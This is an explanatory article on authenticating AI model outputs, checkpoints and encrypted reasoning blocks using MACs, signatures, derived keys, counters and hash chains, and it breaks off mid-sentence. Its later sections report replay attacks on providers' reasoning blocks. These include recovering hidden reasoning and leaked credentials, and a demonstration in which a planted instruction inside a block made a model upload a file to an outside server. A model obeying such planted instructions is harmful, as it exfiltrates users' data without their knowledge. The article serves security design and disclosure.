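# Authenticating AI model outputs and checkpoints with cryptographic keys

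## What does it mean to authenticate a model's output or checkpoint?

Authenticating data means checking where it came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Banks, web browsers and software vendors do this with cryptographic keys, which are secret numbers that a computer uses in a calculation so that nobody without the key can reproduce the result. Companies that build AI models need to authenticate two kinds of data. The first is a model's output, which includes the text a large language model writes and, in many products, a hidden record of its reasoning. The second is a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights (the billions of numbers it learned) at one point in training, usually with its configuration files.

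The need to authenticate a model's output or checkpoint arises in different situations. Many chat services keep no copy of a conversation between turns, so the user's software, called the client, sends the whole conversation back with each new message, including passages marked as the model's earlier replies. A user who can rewrite those passages can steer what the model writes next, so the developer wants to know whether they are genuine. An operator starting a server loads a weight file from storage, and somebody with access to the disk may have replaced it with an older or slightly altered file. A stranger may publish a transcript in which a company's model appears to give dangerous instructions, and the company, the press and the public want to know whether it is real.

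### Origin, integrity, freshness and model identity

These situations raise four separate questions, and a mechanism that answers one may not answer the others. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines data integrity as the property that nobody has changed, destroyed or lost the data, whether by accident or without authority. Origin is who made the data. Origin depends on integrity, because once somebody has altered a message there is no longer a single source to verify. But data can have integrity without a known origin, as when a weight file is unaltered but its author is unknown.

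Shirey calls data fresh if it is recent and "not replayed from some earlier interaction", and notes that checking its origin does not establish this, since genuine data may be of any age. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green describes finding this gap when he sent encrypted reasoning records back to the interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic. Altered records always produced an error, so the services were checking integrity, but they accepted older records that he had left intact. For a weight file, the equivalent failure is an attacker putting a genuine old checkpoint, perhaps one with a known flaw, back into service.

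A tag from a developer's server shows only that the server handled the text, not which exact model produced it, and a developer may run many versions behind one product name. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signed statements about answers that pass through a chain of language-model services, warns against reading such a statement as evidence of which exact model was used. Identifying the model takes other evidence, such as an audit of the model, trusted hardware or disclosure by the provider.

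### The four basic tools

A hash function takes data of any length and returns a short value of fixed length:

H(message) → hash

Changing even one bit of a message will, in practice, change its hash. A cryptographic hash must also resist deliberate attack, so it should be infeasible to find a message that produces a given hash, or a second message with the same hash as a given message. Some uses also require that nobody can find any two messages that share a hash (a collision). Collisions are easier to find than a match to one particular message. For a hash of n bits, Shirey estimates about 2^(n/2) tries to find a collision and about 2ⁿ to find a match to a particular message, so a 256-bit hash offers 128 bits of protection against collisions.

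Anyone can compute a hash because it requires no key. A hash therefore protects a weight file only if the operator got the correct hash through a channel the attacker does not control. An attacker who can replace the file on a download page can also replace the hash printed beside it.

A message authentication code (MAC) closes that hole by adding a secret key:

MAC(key, message) → tag

The checker, who holds the same key, computes the tag again from the message and compares the two. The most familiar construction is HMAC, which Bellare, Canetti and Krawczyk published in 1996. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a draft standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give it as

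HMAC(K, M) = H((K₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ M))

Here K₀ is the key adjusted to the hash function's block length, ipad and opad are two fixed bit patterns, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and ‖ joins them end to end. The outer hash stops an attacker from extending an authenticated message. Several common hash functions, including SHA-256, process a message block by block and output their internal state at the end. If a developer hashed the key followed by the message only once, an attacker who had the tag for a model's reply could resume the calculation from that state and compute a valid tag for the same reply with extra text on the end.

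Digital signatures split the key in two. The signer generates a private key and a matching public key, and then:

Sign(private key, message) → signature

Verify(public key, message, signature) → accept or reject

Signing software normally hashes the message and signs the hash, so a checkpoint of several hundred gigabytes needs only one short signature. But if two messages have the same hash, which is called a collision, a signature on one is also valid for the other, as NIST warned in its 2012 guidance on hash algorithms. A dishonest supplier who could build a harmless and a harmful weight file with the same hash could get the harmless one signed and ship the harmful one.

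Authenticated encryption with associated data hides a message and detects tampering in one operation. McGrew (2008), in *An Interface and Algorithms for Authenticated Encryption*, specifies it as a pair of functions:

Encrypt(key, nonce, plaintext, associated data) → ciphertext

Decrypt(key, nonce, associated data, ciphertext) → plaintext or FAIL

The nonce is a value that the sender uses only once with a given key. The associated data travels unencrypted, but decryption fails if anyone changes it. A developer that gives a client an encrypted reasoning record could put the customer's account number in the associated data, so that its servers can read the number and detect any change the customer makes. If the plaintext is empty, the scheme acts as a MAC on the associated data.

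McGrew also warns about how software assembles that data. If it joins account "12" and model "3" without a separator, the result is the same string as for account "1" and model "23", and an attacker can pass one pair off as the other. McGrew leaves it to the designer of the surrounding system to prevent replay and to decide who may do what with authentic data. What Green observed can therefore happen even when encryption of this kind is good.

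### What counts as a forgery

Cryptographers judge a MAC or a signature scheme by imagining a contest. The attacker lacks the secret key but can collect many genuine messages with their tags, and can usually choose those messages. The attacker wins by producing a valid tag for a single new message, even a meaningless one, which is called an existential forgery. Universal forgery, the ability to tag any message, is much more powerful. A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

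Those terms fit language models rather well, though they seem to give the attacker a lot of power. A user writes the prompts and can often get a sentence tagged just by asking the model to repeat it.

Replay does not count as forgery under this definition, since the attacker presents a message and tag that already existed. A scheme can therefore meet the definition and still accept last month's message today. To prevent replay, the designer has to include a changing value in the data that the tag authenticates. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design that lets customers verify how a provider computed an answer. The client picks a new random nonce of at least 128 bits for every request, so the provider cannot reuse an old response and its proof. Counters and derived keys can also tie a message to its proper time and place.

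The attacker can also guess the tag. If a tag is λ bits long, N different guesses succeed with probability N/2^λ. Sönmez Turan and Brandão allow developers to shorten tags to no less than 32 bits, and they want a careful risk analysis for anything under 64. With a 32-bit tag, about a million guesses (2²⁰) succeed with probability 2²⁰/2³², or 1 in 4,096. This is weak protection for a busy public interface, where an attacker could spread a million failed requests over many accounts. With a 128-bit tag, an attacker who made a billion guesses a second for a hundred years would have roughly a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of success.

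Checking a tag requires the key, so an attacker has to send each guessed tag to the server to learn whether it is valid. The server can count failures, and for shortened tags the draft standard requires a limit after which the developer stops using the key. In the standard's example, with 64-bit tags and a tolerated forgery probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, the limit is 2²⁴ failures, about 17 million. An attacker who has one genuine message and its tag can also guess the key, and can test those guesses on their own computer, where the server can't count them. The key therefore has a separate minimum length of 128 bits.

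### Who needs to do the checking

A MAC is enough when the developer both makes and checks the tag. This is true of the returned conversation, where the client stores the tagged text and sends it back but doesn't need to check the tag. MACs are fast, their tags are short, and the key can stay on the developer's systems.

A MAC is unsuitable for outsiders, because anyone who can check a MAC can also make one. If a company gave its key to every journalist who wanted to verify a transcript, any of them could forge transcripts that pass the check. According to NIST's 2012 guidance, a valid tag assures the checker only that its maker belongs to the group that shares the key. A public key, by contrast, lets people verify signatures without letting them produce any. A weight file that thousands of strangers download, or a transcript that the public should be able to verify, therefore needs a signature.

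The same limit prevents a MAC from settling a dispute between the parties who share its key. Suppose a developer shares a key with a corporate customer so that the customer can confirm that replies arrive unaltered. The customer later sues over harmful advice in a reply and produces the text with a valid tag, but the developer denies that its system sent it. Each party knows whether it made the tag, but a judge can't tell. Given the key, the judge can confirm that the tag is correct, but the customer could have computed it too. Sönmez Turan and Brandão say that a MAC's assurance is not transferable to third parties. Some designers want this property. The chat protocol Off-the-Record Messaging deliberately publishes its used MAC keys so that a leaked conversation doesn't prove who wrote it.

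With a signature, the customer has a much stronger case, because the customer never held the private key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* describes a signature as evidence that the recipient can show a third party. To disown the reply, the developer would have to argue that someone had stolen or misused its key. This works only if the signature is still attached. The stranger with the transcript may have copied only the words, and a missing signature doesn't prove that the words are fake.

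### Adversaries, and where the key sits

Authentication schemes face several kinds of adversary, which need different defences. A forger has no key and tries to produce new text with a valid tag. A tamperer edits something genuine, such as a stored conversation or a weight file. Any secure MAC or signature scheme defeats both. A replayer presents genuine material unchanged, but at the wrong time or in the wrong account. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) proposes a defence against replay by other users, in which the provider ties each reasoning record to one user and rejects it if anyone else submits it.

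An insider with legitimate access to the key, or to the machine that applies it, can obtain a valid tag for anything, and cryptography cannot prevent this. Someone who steals a checkpoint can run it elsewhere. Authentication does not prevent the theft, and the stolen copy passes every integrity check because it is identical to the original. The model itself is also a potential threat. Its behaviour is learned and its developer cannot fully predict it, so a model with access to a key may reveal the key or use it on the wrong text.

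How much harm the last two can do depends heavily on where the developer keeps the key. The developer can keep it in separate software that receives the model's finished text and computes a tag over it. The model has no access to the key, so no prompt can extract it, and a thief who takes only the weights does not get it. However, this software will tag any string it receives, whether or not a model wrote it.

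The key can also be used by the code that picks the next token. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and separate code then chooses one. That code can use a secret key to bias its choices, which adds a statistical pattern, called a watermark, to the text. The watermark survives copying and pasting. The key is still outside the weights, so someone who steals the weights can run them with ordinary selection code that leaves no watermark.

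The key can also be in the model's own weights or context (the text the model reads while it works). Every copy of the weights would include a key stored in them, and anyone who can persuade the model to repeat a key in its context can get that key. A developer that put a key in the conversation and then encrypted the conversation with that same key would also break one of McGrew's rules, which forbids copying the secret key into any other input to the encryption.

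### What a valid tag leaves open

Even a perfect check with a securely stored key can establish only the history of the data. Shirey's definition of integrity explicitly excludes the correctness of the information and the trustworthiness of its source. If a model invents a court case, the server tags it exactly as it would tag a real citation. If somebody planted a hidden behaviour in a checkpoint before the developer signed it, the checkpoint will still pass the check with that behaviour in place. A tag also doesn't mean that anyone approved the content, since on most services software would apply it automatically to millions of replies that no employee has read.

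## How do derived keys and counters stop reuse in the wrong place?

If a developer tagged every record its services produce with one secret key, a customer could copy a genuine record from one account to another, or resubmit it a month later, and it would still pass the check. Designers of payment cards and encrypted internet connections have long dealt with both problems. They give each account or device its own key, so a message copied to another account or device fails the check. They also number the messages, so the receiver can recognise one it has already accepted.

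### Making many keys from one

Storing a separate random key for each of several million accounts would be awkward to do securely. Designers instead calculate the keys from a single master key whenever they need them, a technique known as key diversification. In its simplest form:

child key = HMAC(parent key, label)

The label can be public, for example "account 4417". The same parent key and label always give the same child key, so a server can delete the child key after using it and calculate it again later.

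HMAC suits this job because its outputs look like unrelated random numbers to anyone who lacks the parent key. A thief who steals the key for account 4417 can't use it to calculate the key for account 4418 directly, but can guess parent keys until one reproduces the stolen key. Chen (2022) states in *Recommendation for Key Derivation Using Pseudorandom Functions* that this search can take up to 2^w attempts for a parent key of w bits. No computer could finish it for a 256-bit key.

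The most widely used recipe comes from Krawczyk and Eronen (2010), in *HMAC-based Extract-and-Expand Key Derivation Function (HKDF)*. It has two steps:

Extract: PRK = HMAC(salt, input secret)

Expand: T(1) = HMAC(PRK, info ‖ 0x01), T(2) = HMAC(PRK, T(1) ‖ info ‖ 0x02), and so on

The extract step turns a secret that may be uneven or partly predictable into a uniform key, PRK. The salt is a random value that need not be secret. The expand step produces as many blocks of key material as the application needs, up to 255. With SHA-256 each block is 32 bytes, so a 256-bit key needs only the first block, T(1). The info field is the label, and Krawczyk and Eronen suggest putting protocol numbers and user identities in it so that the same secret gives different keys in different contexts.

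A developer whose master key came from a good random generator can skip HKDF's extract step. If the master key came from a password, neither the extract step nor the expand step will make it secure. HKDF can concentrate the randomness in its input but cannot add any, so an attacker could still find the key by trying likely passwords.

Chen's document, which is the NIST standard on the subject, covers only the expand step and lays out the label in more detail. In the version that numbers its blocks with a counter, block i of the new key is

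K(i) = HMAC(parent key, i ‖ Label ‖ 0x00 ‖ Context ‖ L)

Label gives the purpose of the key, Context identifies who will use it, and L is its length in bits. The zero byte marks where Label ends. As with the associated data in authenticated encryption, the encoding must be unambiguous, or two different accounts could get the same key. Chen also requires that a key used to derive other keys be used for nothing else. If two machines use different contexts, they derive different keys and their exchange fails, which at least exposes the mismatch.

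All of this is routine engineering. NVIDIA provides the NIST function in both hardware and software on its Jetson computers, and the *Software APIs* documentation for OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, includes code for the HMAC version.

### A hierarchy for checkpoints and accounts

The standards do not discuss language models, but their functions fit a developer with several checkpoints and many customers. Let Derive stand for either function, with a label and a context as inputs. A hypothetical developer could then calculate:

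checkpoint key = Derive(master key, "checkpoint", H(checkpoint))

account key = Derive(checkpoint key, "account", account number)

tag = HMAC(account key, record)

Suppose account 4417 is using checkpoint A. The signing service, which is software outside the model, derives A's key from the hash of A's files, derives the account key from A's key, and tags the record with it. When the customer sends the record back, the service repeats the calculation and compares tags. If somebody submits the record from account 4418, or the conversation has moved to checkpoint B, the service derives a different key, gets a different tag and rejects the record. With ten checkpoints and a million accounts there are ten million account keys, and the developer stores none of them.

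The developer could get the same two rejections with a single key by having the tag also cover the account number and the checkpoint's hash. Separate keys are still worth using because they limit the damage from a theft.

| Stolen key | What the thief can forge | What the thief still cannot forge |
|---|---|---|
| Account key | Records for one account on one checkpoint | Records for other accounts, or for the same account on another checkpoint |
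| Checkpoint key | Records for every account on that checkpoint | Records for any other checkpoint |
| Master key | Any record | Nothing |

The developer could keep the master key in a protected hardware module and send each group of servers only the key for the checkpoint they run, so that a break-in at one group does not expose the keys for other checkpoints. If the developer also watermarks its text, it can derive the watermark key from the master key with a different label, so that a thief who took the watermark key from the code that picks the next token could not use it to make tags.

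If a checkpoint key is stolen, deriving it again gives the same key, because the weights and their hash have not changed. The context therefore needs a version number that the developer can raise after a theft. Key derivation also doesn't check that the hash supplied in the context matches the running model, so a server with the master key can derive checkpoint A's key while running checkpoint B.

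### DICE: deriving a key from measured code

Device manufacturers have a working answer to the problem of the false claim. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) specifies a small component, DICE for short, that runs each time a device restarts, before the ordinary software does. DICE hashes the first program that is due to run, which the specification calls measuring it, and combines the hash with a secret unique to the device:

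program's secret = HMAC(device secret, H(program))

DICE then blocks access to the device secret until the next restart, gives the program its own secret and starts it. If malware has replaced the program, the hash is different and so is the secret. The malware cannot calculate the original program's secret without the device secret, which is no longer readable. In the hierarchy above, by contrast, any software with the master key can derive the key of any checkpoint.

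The Trusted Computing Group lists embedded devices, controllers inside larger machines and the early boot stages of computers among current uses of DICE. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* extends the method to later programs in a system. Each program measures the next one and derives a secret for it, using its own secret in place of the device secret. It must then lock or destroy its own secret before the next program starts. The last program's secret therefore depends on every program before it.

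In principle, the last link could be a set of model weights. The loading software would hash the checkpoint and derive a key from the result. Both specifications are about device software, so this would be an application of the design rather than part of it. For very large files, Google's profile lets the program use the root of a hash tree, which is made by hashing the file in blocks, then hashing groups of those hashes, and so on until one value remains. The system then has to check each block against the tree as it loads, or somebody could swap one after the measurement.

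A key derived this way can't be stored in the weights, because adding it would change the checkpoint's hash, and the new hash would give a different key. DICE avoids this problem by passing the secret to the program when it starts, and a developer would have to pass the key to the serving software the same way.

Deriving account keys from a hash of the checkpoint also means that every key changes when the developer releases a new checkpoint, so records from conversations already under way stop passing verification. Google's profile handles the equivalent problem by deriving two secrets. One depends on the exact code and changes with every update, while the other depends only on stable facts, such as whose signature the device accepts on its software, and stays the same. A model developer could likewise derive its account keys from a product name so that conversations continue across updates,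 but a valid tag would no longer be tied to a particular checkpoint.

Some versions of DICE let the manufacturer update DICE itself. Those updates don't change the secret, so users have to trust the manufacturer's update process. A program can also leak its secret through a bug, and anyone who obtains the secret can impersonate the device. The Trusted Computing Group suggests fixing the bug, since the corrected program has a new hash and therefore a new secret.

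### Nonces, timestamps, counters and hash chains

Derived keys confine a record to one account and one checkpoint, but the record remains valid there for as long as the key does. To recognise a repeat, the verifier (the software that checks the tag) needs information from outside the record, such as a clock reading or stored data about what it has already accepted. The common methods differ mainly in how much the verifier has to store.

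The verifier can choose a random nonce and send it to the other side, which includes it in the tagged reply. The verifier stores the nonce only until the reply arrives. Microsoft's *RFC 9334 RATS architecture alignment* describes a Microsoft toolkit for AI agents that works this way. One agent sends another a 16-byte nonce, the second agent signs it as part of its answer, and the software ignores any saved result from an earlier exchange. This authenticates one agent to another, but not the text a model writes.

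The method suits live exchanges, but a returned conversation contains records that the server tagged before the present request existed. The server would have to put a nonce in each record it makes and keep a list of the nonces it has accepted. A service that accepts 10,000 records a second, each with a 16-byte nonce, would add nearly 14 gigabytes a day to that list, and it could not delete any entries while the key was in use.

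Timestamps need almost no storage. The verifier compares the time in the record with its own clock and rejects anything too old, but an attacker can still repeat a record within the permitted age. To prevent this, the verifier can also store recent nonces and delete each one when its record expires. With a five-minute limit, the same service would store three million nonces, or 48 megabytes. Five minutes is too short for a chat because people return to conversations after a weekend, but a one-week limit would give an attacker a week to repeat a record.

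Clocks can also be wrong. *RATS Arch & Terms* (Birkholz, 2023), a reference design for checking the state of remote machines, lists epoch identifiers as an alternative to synchronised clocks and nonces. *Epoch Markers* (Fossati, Pan and Bormann, 2025) describes a central service that sends every machine the same marker at intervals. Each new marker starts a new period, so the receiving machines do not need accurate clocks of their own.

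With a counter, the sender numbers each message in order and includes the number in what the tag authenticates. The verifier stores the highest number it has accepted from each sender and rejects any message whose number is not higher. Storing one 8-byte number for each of a million accounts takes 8 megabytes, however many messages each account has sent. The count has to be stored outside the model because the weights do not change while the model answers, and many copies may be running at once.

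A hash chain links each record to everything before it:

h(n) = H(h(n−1) ‖ record n)

If the tag on record n covers h(n), nobody can remove, edit or reorder an earlier record without making the tag fail. To detect replay, the verifier must also store the latest hash, which takes 32 bytes per conversation. Otherwise, a user could resubmit last month's whole conversation with an intact chain and a valid tag.

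### A window of 64 numbers

A verifier that accepts only rising numbers will reject genuine messages that arrive late. This happens often on the internet because packets (the small pieces that computers divide data into) can take different routes. IPsec, a family of protocols that protect internet traffic packet by packet, solves this with an acceptance window. *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (Kent, 2005) requires receivers to support a window of at least 32 packets and recommends 64 as the default.

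Suppose the highest number that the receiver has accepted is 1,003. A window of 64 runs from 940 to 1,003, since 1,003 − 64 + 1 = 940, and the receiver keeps one bit for each number in it to show whether that packet has arrived. Four packets now come in:

- A second packet numbered 1,003 arrives. Its bit is already set, so the receiver refuses it.
- Packet 990 arrives for the first time. If its tag is valid, the receiver accepts it and sets the bit, and will refuse any later copy.
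- Packet 930 arrives. It is below the window, so the receiver refuses it, even if it is genuine and merely slow. The receiver no longer has any record of whether it accepted 930 before.
- Packet 1,010 arrives. If its tag is valid, the receiver accepts it and moves the window to cover 947 to 1,010.

The whole memory is one number and 64 bits, or 16 bytes if the number takes 8.

A receiver may check a packet's number before its tag, to avoid checking tags on obvious duplicates, but Kent allows the window to move only after the tag has passed. Otherwise an attacker could send a forged packet numbered 5,000,000, the window would jump there, and the receiver would refuse all the genuine traffic that followed. The numbers must also never restart under the same key, or old packets would look new. A 32-bit counter runs out after about 4.3 billion packets, so the two sides have to agree on a new key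 before then.

This is established practice, but chat services would have to adapt it. An IPsec receiver should receive each packet once, whereas a chat client sends the entire conversation back on every turn. If the server accepted each record only once, ordinary conversations would fail on the third turn, when the client sends the first record back for the second time. A developer could instead apply the counter only to the newest record in each request and use a hash chain to check the older ones. The window can shrink to a single number if the client sends its requests one at a time, but a client that runs several requests in parallel would need a wider one.

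### Many servers, one counter

The many machines that run a large service must all agree on the next number. Suppose two servers have both recorded that account 4417 has reached 1,003, and each tags a new record at the same moment. Both records get the number 1,004, and the verifier will refuse whichever comes back later, though both are genuine. For IPsec, Kent specifies no replay protection when several senders share one set of keys, and recommends turning off the number check unless the senders have arranged another mechanism.

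The developer could include the server's name in the context used to derive keys, so that each server has its own key for the account and can keep its own counter. The verifier then needs a separate window for every server that the account has used. At 16 bytes per window, 500 servers would take 8 kilobytes per account, or 8 gigabytes for a million accounts if every account had used every server. Separate keys work better than handing out numbers in blocks, say 1,001 to 2,000 for server A and 2,001 to 3,000 for server B. Blocks would also prevent repeated numbers, but B's first record would move the account's window to 1,938–2,001, and the verifier would then refuse A's record 1,004.

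Checking records is harder to split across servers than tagging them. If two servers keep separate windows, an attacker can send the same record to both, and each will accept it as new. The developer can prevent this by sending all of an account's requests to one server, or by keeping the windows in a shared database that checks and marks a number in a single step. Both options reduce speed or reliability, and the first stops working if that server fails.

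IPsec operators face this problem when a standby machine takes over from a failed one. According to an early draft from the IETF, the body that publishes the internet's technical standards, copying the counters across after every message takes a lot of resources. Operators normally copy them at intervals, so the standby machine starts with counters that are out of date. Singh's *Protocol Support for High Availability of IKEv2/IPsec* is the finished standard for resynchronizing the counters. In another early IETF draft, the machine that takes over raises its outgoing counters and tells the other side the new values. This skips some numbers, which is harmless, to avoid the harm of using one twice.

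### A verifier restored from backup

A failed disk can do more damage than a failed server, because restoring a backup brings back old counter values. Suppose the developer backs up its counters when account 4417 has reached 940. The account goes on to 1,003, the disk fails, and the developer restores the backup. The window now runs from 877 to 940, so the verifier treats all 63 records from 941 to 1,003 as new, and an attacker who kept copies can use each of them again. If the same database also supplies the numbers for new records, the service will assign 941 to a second record.

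After an accident, the developer can move the counters ahead. If no account uses more than 10,000 numbers between backups, the service can restart account 4417 at 10,941 and reject any lower number. It could instead raise a version number in the key's context, which makes every old tag fail. Either way, some customers' open conversations will stop working.

This works only if the developer knows that a restoration took place. An intruder who controls the disk can secretly restore an old copy of the verifier's counters. A tag on the saved counters doesn't prevent this, because the old copy is genuine and its tag is valid.

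A hardware counter can detect when an old saved state has been restored. It is a number inside a security chip that software can raise but never lower, and restoring a disk does not affect it. Each time the service saves its state, it raises the counter, say from 57 to 58, and includes 58 in the tagged data. When the service starts, it compares the number in the saved state with the one on the chip. If the saved state contains 57 and the chip reads 58, the state is old and the service should not start. The designer also has to plan for a power cut between raising the counter and saving the state, which would cause a mismatch even if nobody had tampered with anything.

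Security chips are usually too slow to count every message on a busy service. If the service raises the hardware counter only once every 1,000 messages, an intruder can roll the service's message count back by up to 1,000 without the chip detecting it.

DICE does not prevent this sort of rollback by itself. If somebody reinstalls an old version of a program, DICE derives that version's secret again. Google describes an optional addition for stored data, in which special hardware derives keys for the current software version and earlier ones, but never later ones. New software can then read old data, but old software reinstalled by an attacker cannot read data encrypted under a newer version's key. Putting an old weight file back into service raises the same problem on a larger scale.

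### When a user forks a conversation

Many chat products let a user go back to an earlier point, change the question and continue from there. Suppose the server has issued record 5 in a conversation. The user sends it back with the request "make it shorter", and the server marks 5 as used and issues record 6. The user then returns to record 5 and asks for a longer version instead. A server that enforces a strict counter refuses this request because 5 has already been used. If the server allows it, the conversation has two branches, each with its own record 6. The server can also receive the same record twice when somebody opens a conversation in two browser tabs, or when a connection drops and the client resends its last request.

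No cryptographic check can distinguish this user from an attacker, because both present a genuine record from the right account, at a point where it was once the newest, and they differ only in intent. IPsec doesn't have this problem because no honest sender wants the receiver to accept the same packet twice.

A hash chain stops the user from attaching one branch's record to the other, because the two versions of record 6 follow different questions and their tags therefore cover different histories. This needs no stored memory, but it doesn't limit the number of branches. Somebody could submit record 5 a thousand times with a thousand different questions, perhaps to draw out what an encrypted reasoning block contains. The developer could give each record a random identifier, count how often it comes back, and refuse it after, say, 20 uses. At 18 bytes per record, a million conversations of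 50 records would take 900 megabytes. The developer would have to guess how often honest users resubmit a record, and a few of them would still reach the limit.

How strictly a developer should check for reuse depends on what a repeated message can do. If a tagged message authorises a payment or sends an email, accepting it twice repeats the action, so a strict counter is worth the inconvenience. If the record only lets the model continue a conversation, a repeat by the same user mostly produces another reply, which they could also get from the product's "regenerate" button. A developer can reasonably tie such records to the account and the preceding conversation without using a counter.

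## How do AI companies authenticate their models' hidden reasoning?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the user sees only the answer and perhaps a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google encrypt the full reasoning, send it to the customer's software as a reasoning block, and accept it back on the next turn. In May 2026 an outside test found that OpenAI and Anthropic refused altered blocks but accepted genuine ones copied from other conversations and accounts. Anthropic has since tied its blocks to the model, the conversation and, for some models, the account.

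### Why the reasoning leaves the server

Providers hide the reasoning mainly because a competitor could train its own model on it. This practice, called distillation, works better with the full reasoning than with final answers alone. The reasoning can also contain harmful or private material that the model leaves out of its answer.

AI providers can't always hide a model's reasoning by keeping it on their own servers. As Matthew Green explains in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the server often keeps no lasting record of a conversation. Some customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing, and others prefer to manage the history themselves. This matters most when a model uses tools, because it may reason, ask the client to run a program, and then need its earlier reasoning to interpret the result. If the provider has neither stored that reasoning nor sent it to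 the client, the model has to redo it.

The provider authenticates the hidden reasoning because a model treats its earlier reasoning as its own, so a customer who could rewrite it could steer the model.

### One block through two turns

Suppose a programmer's client sends a model the message "Fix the failing test". The block then goes through four stages:

1. The model reasons about the request, decides that it needs more information, and writes a visible reply asking which file the test is in.
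2. The provider's server seals the reasoning with authenticated encryption, as Encrypt(key, nonce, reasoning, associated data). The resulting block holds the nonce, the ciphertext and a tag. Depending on the provider, a header may also name the model, the format version and the key.
3. The client stores the block beside the visible reply. When the programmer types the file name, the client sends back the whole conversation, with the block unchanged.
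4. The server checks the tag and decrypts the block. If anybody has altered the block, decryption fails and the server returns an error. Otherwise the server puts the reasoning back in its place in the conversation, and the model continues from there.

The key stays in the server's software throughout. The model reads the decrypted text but has no need of the key.

This account is partly a reconstruction, because no provider had published a detailed description of its method by July 2026. Green noticed that the blocks grew when a model thought for longer, as an encrypted copy of the reasoning would. He thought OpenAI's blocks might follow Fernet, a public format for encrypted tokens, but called this partly a guess. Anthropic names its field "signature", but Green found no digital signature there when he tested it, and Anthropic describes the field as an encrypted copy of the full reasoning.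 A digital signature is unnecessary because only the provider checks the block.

### Green's replay tests

Green came across the blocks when an AI agent he was setting up returned an error about a signature. Any change to the encrypted data produced an error, even swapping in a field from another genuine block.

He then sent back older blocks unchanged, and the servers accepted them out of order, in other sessions and in other accounts. OpenAI's service also accepted blocks that a different OpenAI model had produced. Anthropic's models were more restrictive about blocks from other models.

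Even if a server accepts a block, the model may ignore its contents. To test whether a model would use them, Green had one reason about a social security number in one session, then replayed the block in a new session on another account. GPT-5.5 produced the same number without any prompting. But most of his replays had no visible effect, and when he had told the model in the first session to keep something secret, the model in the second mostly didn't reveal it either. Green showed that reasoning from one account could reach a conversation in another, but he had no reliable way to read it.

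Green inferred that each provider was probably using a single global key for all its customers' reasoning. The inference is reasonable, but the tests don't quite prove it. Replay across accounts would also work if the server held a separate key for each account and chose the key from a label in the block, without comparing that label with the account making the request. In either case, the check didn't depend on which account made the request.

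A global key would matter most to customers who have asked the provider to store nothing. Their reasoning is stored on their own machines, but one key, which Green thought the providers rarely changed, would decrypt all of it. He also warned companies that build chat products on these services that users who can insert structured data into the conversation might add a reasoning block from elsewhere.

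Green reported his findings to both companies. OpenAI told him it could not reproduce them, and he sent his scripts too late to change the outcome. Anthropic saw no security implications in the replays but said it might warn developers in its documentation. Green said Anthropic's decision was fine, but he urged both companies to prevent blocks from working across sessions and accounts, even without a known attack.

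### What replay exposed

The attack came within three months. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (August 2026), Alexander Panfilov and colleagues report recovering hidden text from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models by replaying blocks. In their early July tests, blocks worked across sessions, users and models. The Gemini models they tested could all use one another's blocks. So could the Claude models, except that Claude Fable 5's blocks worked only with Fable 5 itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could use blocks from each other and from earlier generations, but the older OpenAI models they tested could not use one another's.

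There are ordinary reasons to allow this. A customer may want to move a long conversation to a cheaper model, branch from an earlier point, or delete old turns to save space. A portable block remains usable after any of these changes.

Nobody outside the companies has the original reasoning to compare with the recovered text, so Panfilov and colleagues compared the length of each recovered text with the number of reasoning tokens the provider had reported. The two were close for most of the 120 programming problems they used. This is good evidence that they recovered roughly the whole text, but it can't confirm every word.

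Developers often post complete records of their AI agents' work on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code, models and data, without removing the encrypted blocks. The researchers then collected records from 6,708 sessions, decoded 315,320 blocks, and had a language model label the private information in them. They counted 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys.

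Those totals include benchmark sessions, in which researchers had given an agent an invented person's details. One such persona had a passport number, a date of birth and a payment card. Genuine user sessions alone yielded 126 working or once-working secrets: 62 API keys (the codes that give software access to a paid service), 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys. They also yielded 30 personal email addresses, 36 postal addresses and 130 names.

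Of 704 private items that the researchers recovered from genuine sessions, 640 also appeared in the visible conversation, so anyone reading the published transcript could have found them without decrypting anything. The other 64, or about 9%, are still troubling because their owners had no means of finding them. Some may have come from the model's stored memory of the user, and others may have remained in a block after the user had cleaned the visible text. Asking an agent to remove secrets from a project before publishing it could also cause a leak, because the model sometimes listed those secrets in its hidden reasoning.

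Replay also let attackers target other users. An attacker could publish a session containing a block with a hidden instruction, and anyone who continued the session would feed the block to their own model. In one of the researchers' demonstrations, the model followed such an instruction and uploaded a file to an outside server. The user could not have spotted the instruction by reading the conversation, and the block's tag was valid because the provider's server had made it.

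Panfilov and colleagues reported the problem to the providers before publishing. All of them acknowledged the report, and afterwards the same attacks no longer worked. The researchers attribute this to measures the providers took, but outsiders can't tell from a failed attack which measure stopped it. A provider could have tied the blocks to their context, or trained its models to refuse to repeat hidden reasoning, which would leave the blocks as portable as before.

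### Three ways to tie a block down

In an appendix, the researchers make three main cryptographic proposals for a provider's blocks: an account identifier, a hash chain and a rule that the server accepts each block only once.

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account identifier in the associated data | Use of a block by a different account | Replay by the account that created it | Conversations lose their reasoning when they change accounts |
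| Hash chain | Moving a single block into an unrelated conversation | Replay of a whole conversation in order | Shortened and branched histories need special treatment |
| Single acceptance | Any second use of a block | A thief who uses a block before its owner does | The server must remember used blocks, and ordinary resending fails |

The account identifier is the easiest to check, because the login already identifies who is making the request. The server can compare that account with the one in the block without storing anything. This check would have stopped the researchers from decoding strangers' public blocks, and would also stop an attacker from planting a block in a stranger's session. It would not stop a customer from recovering reasoning from blocks made in their own account, which is how a competitor would normally collect training data.

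The hash chain addresses that customer. Each block carries a value that depends on the one before it:

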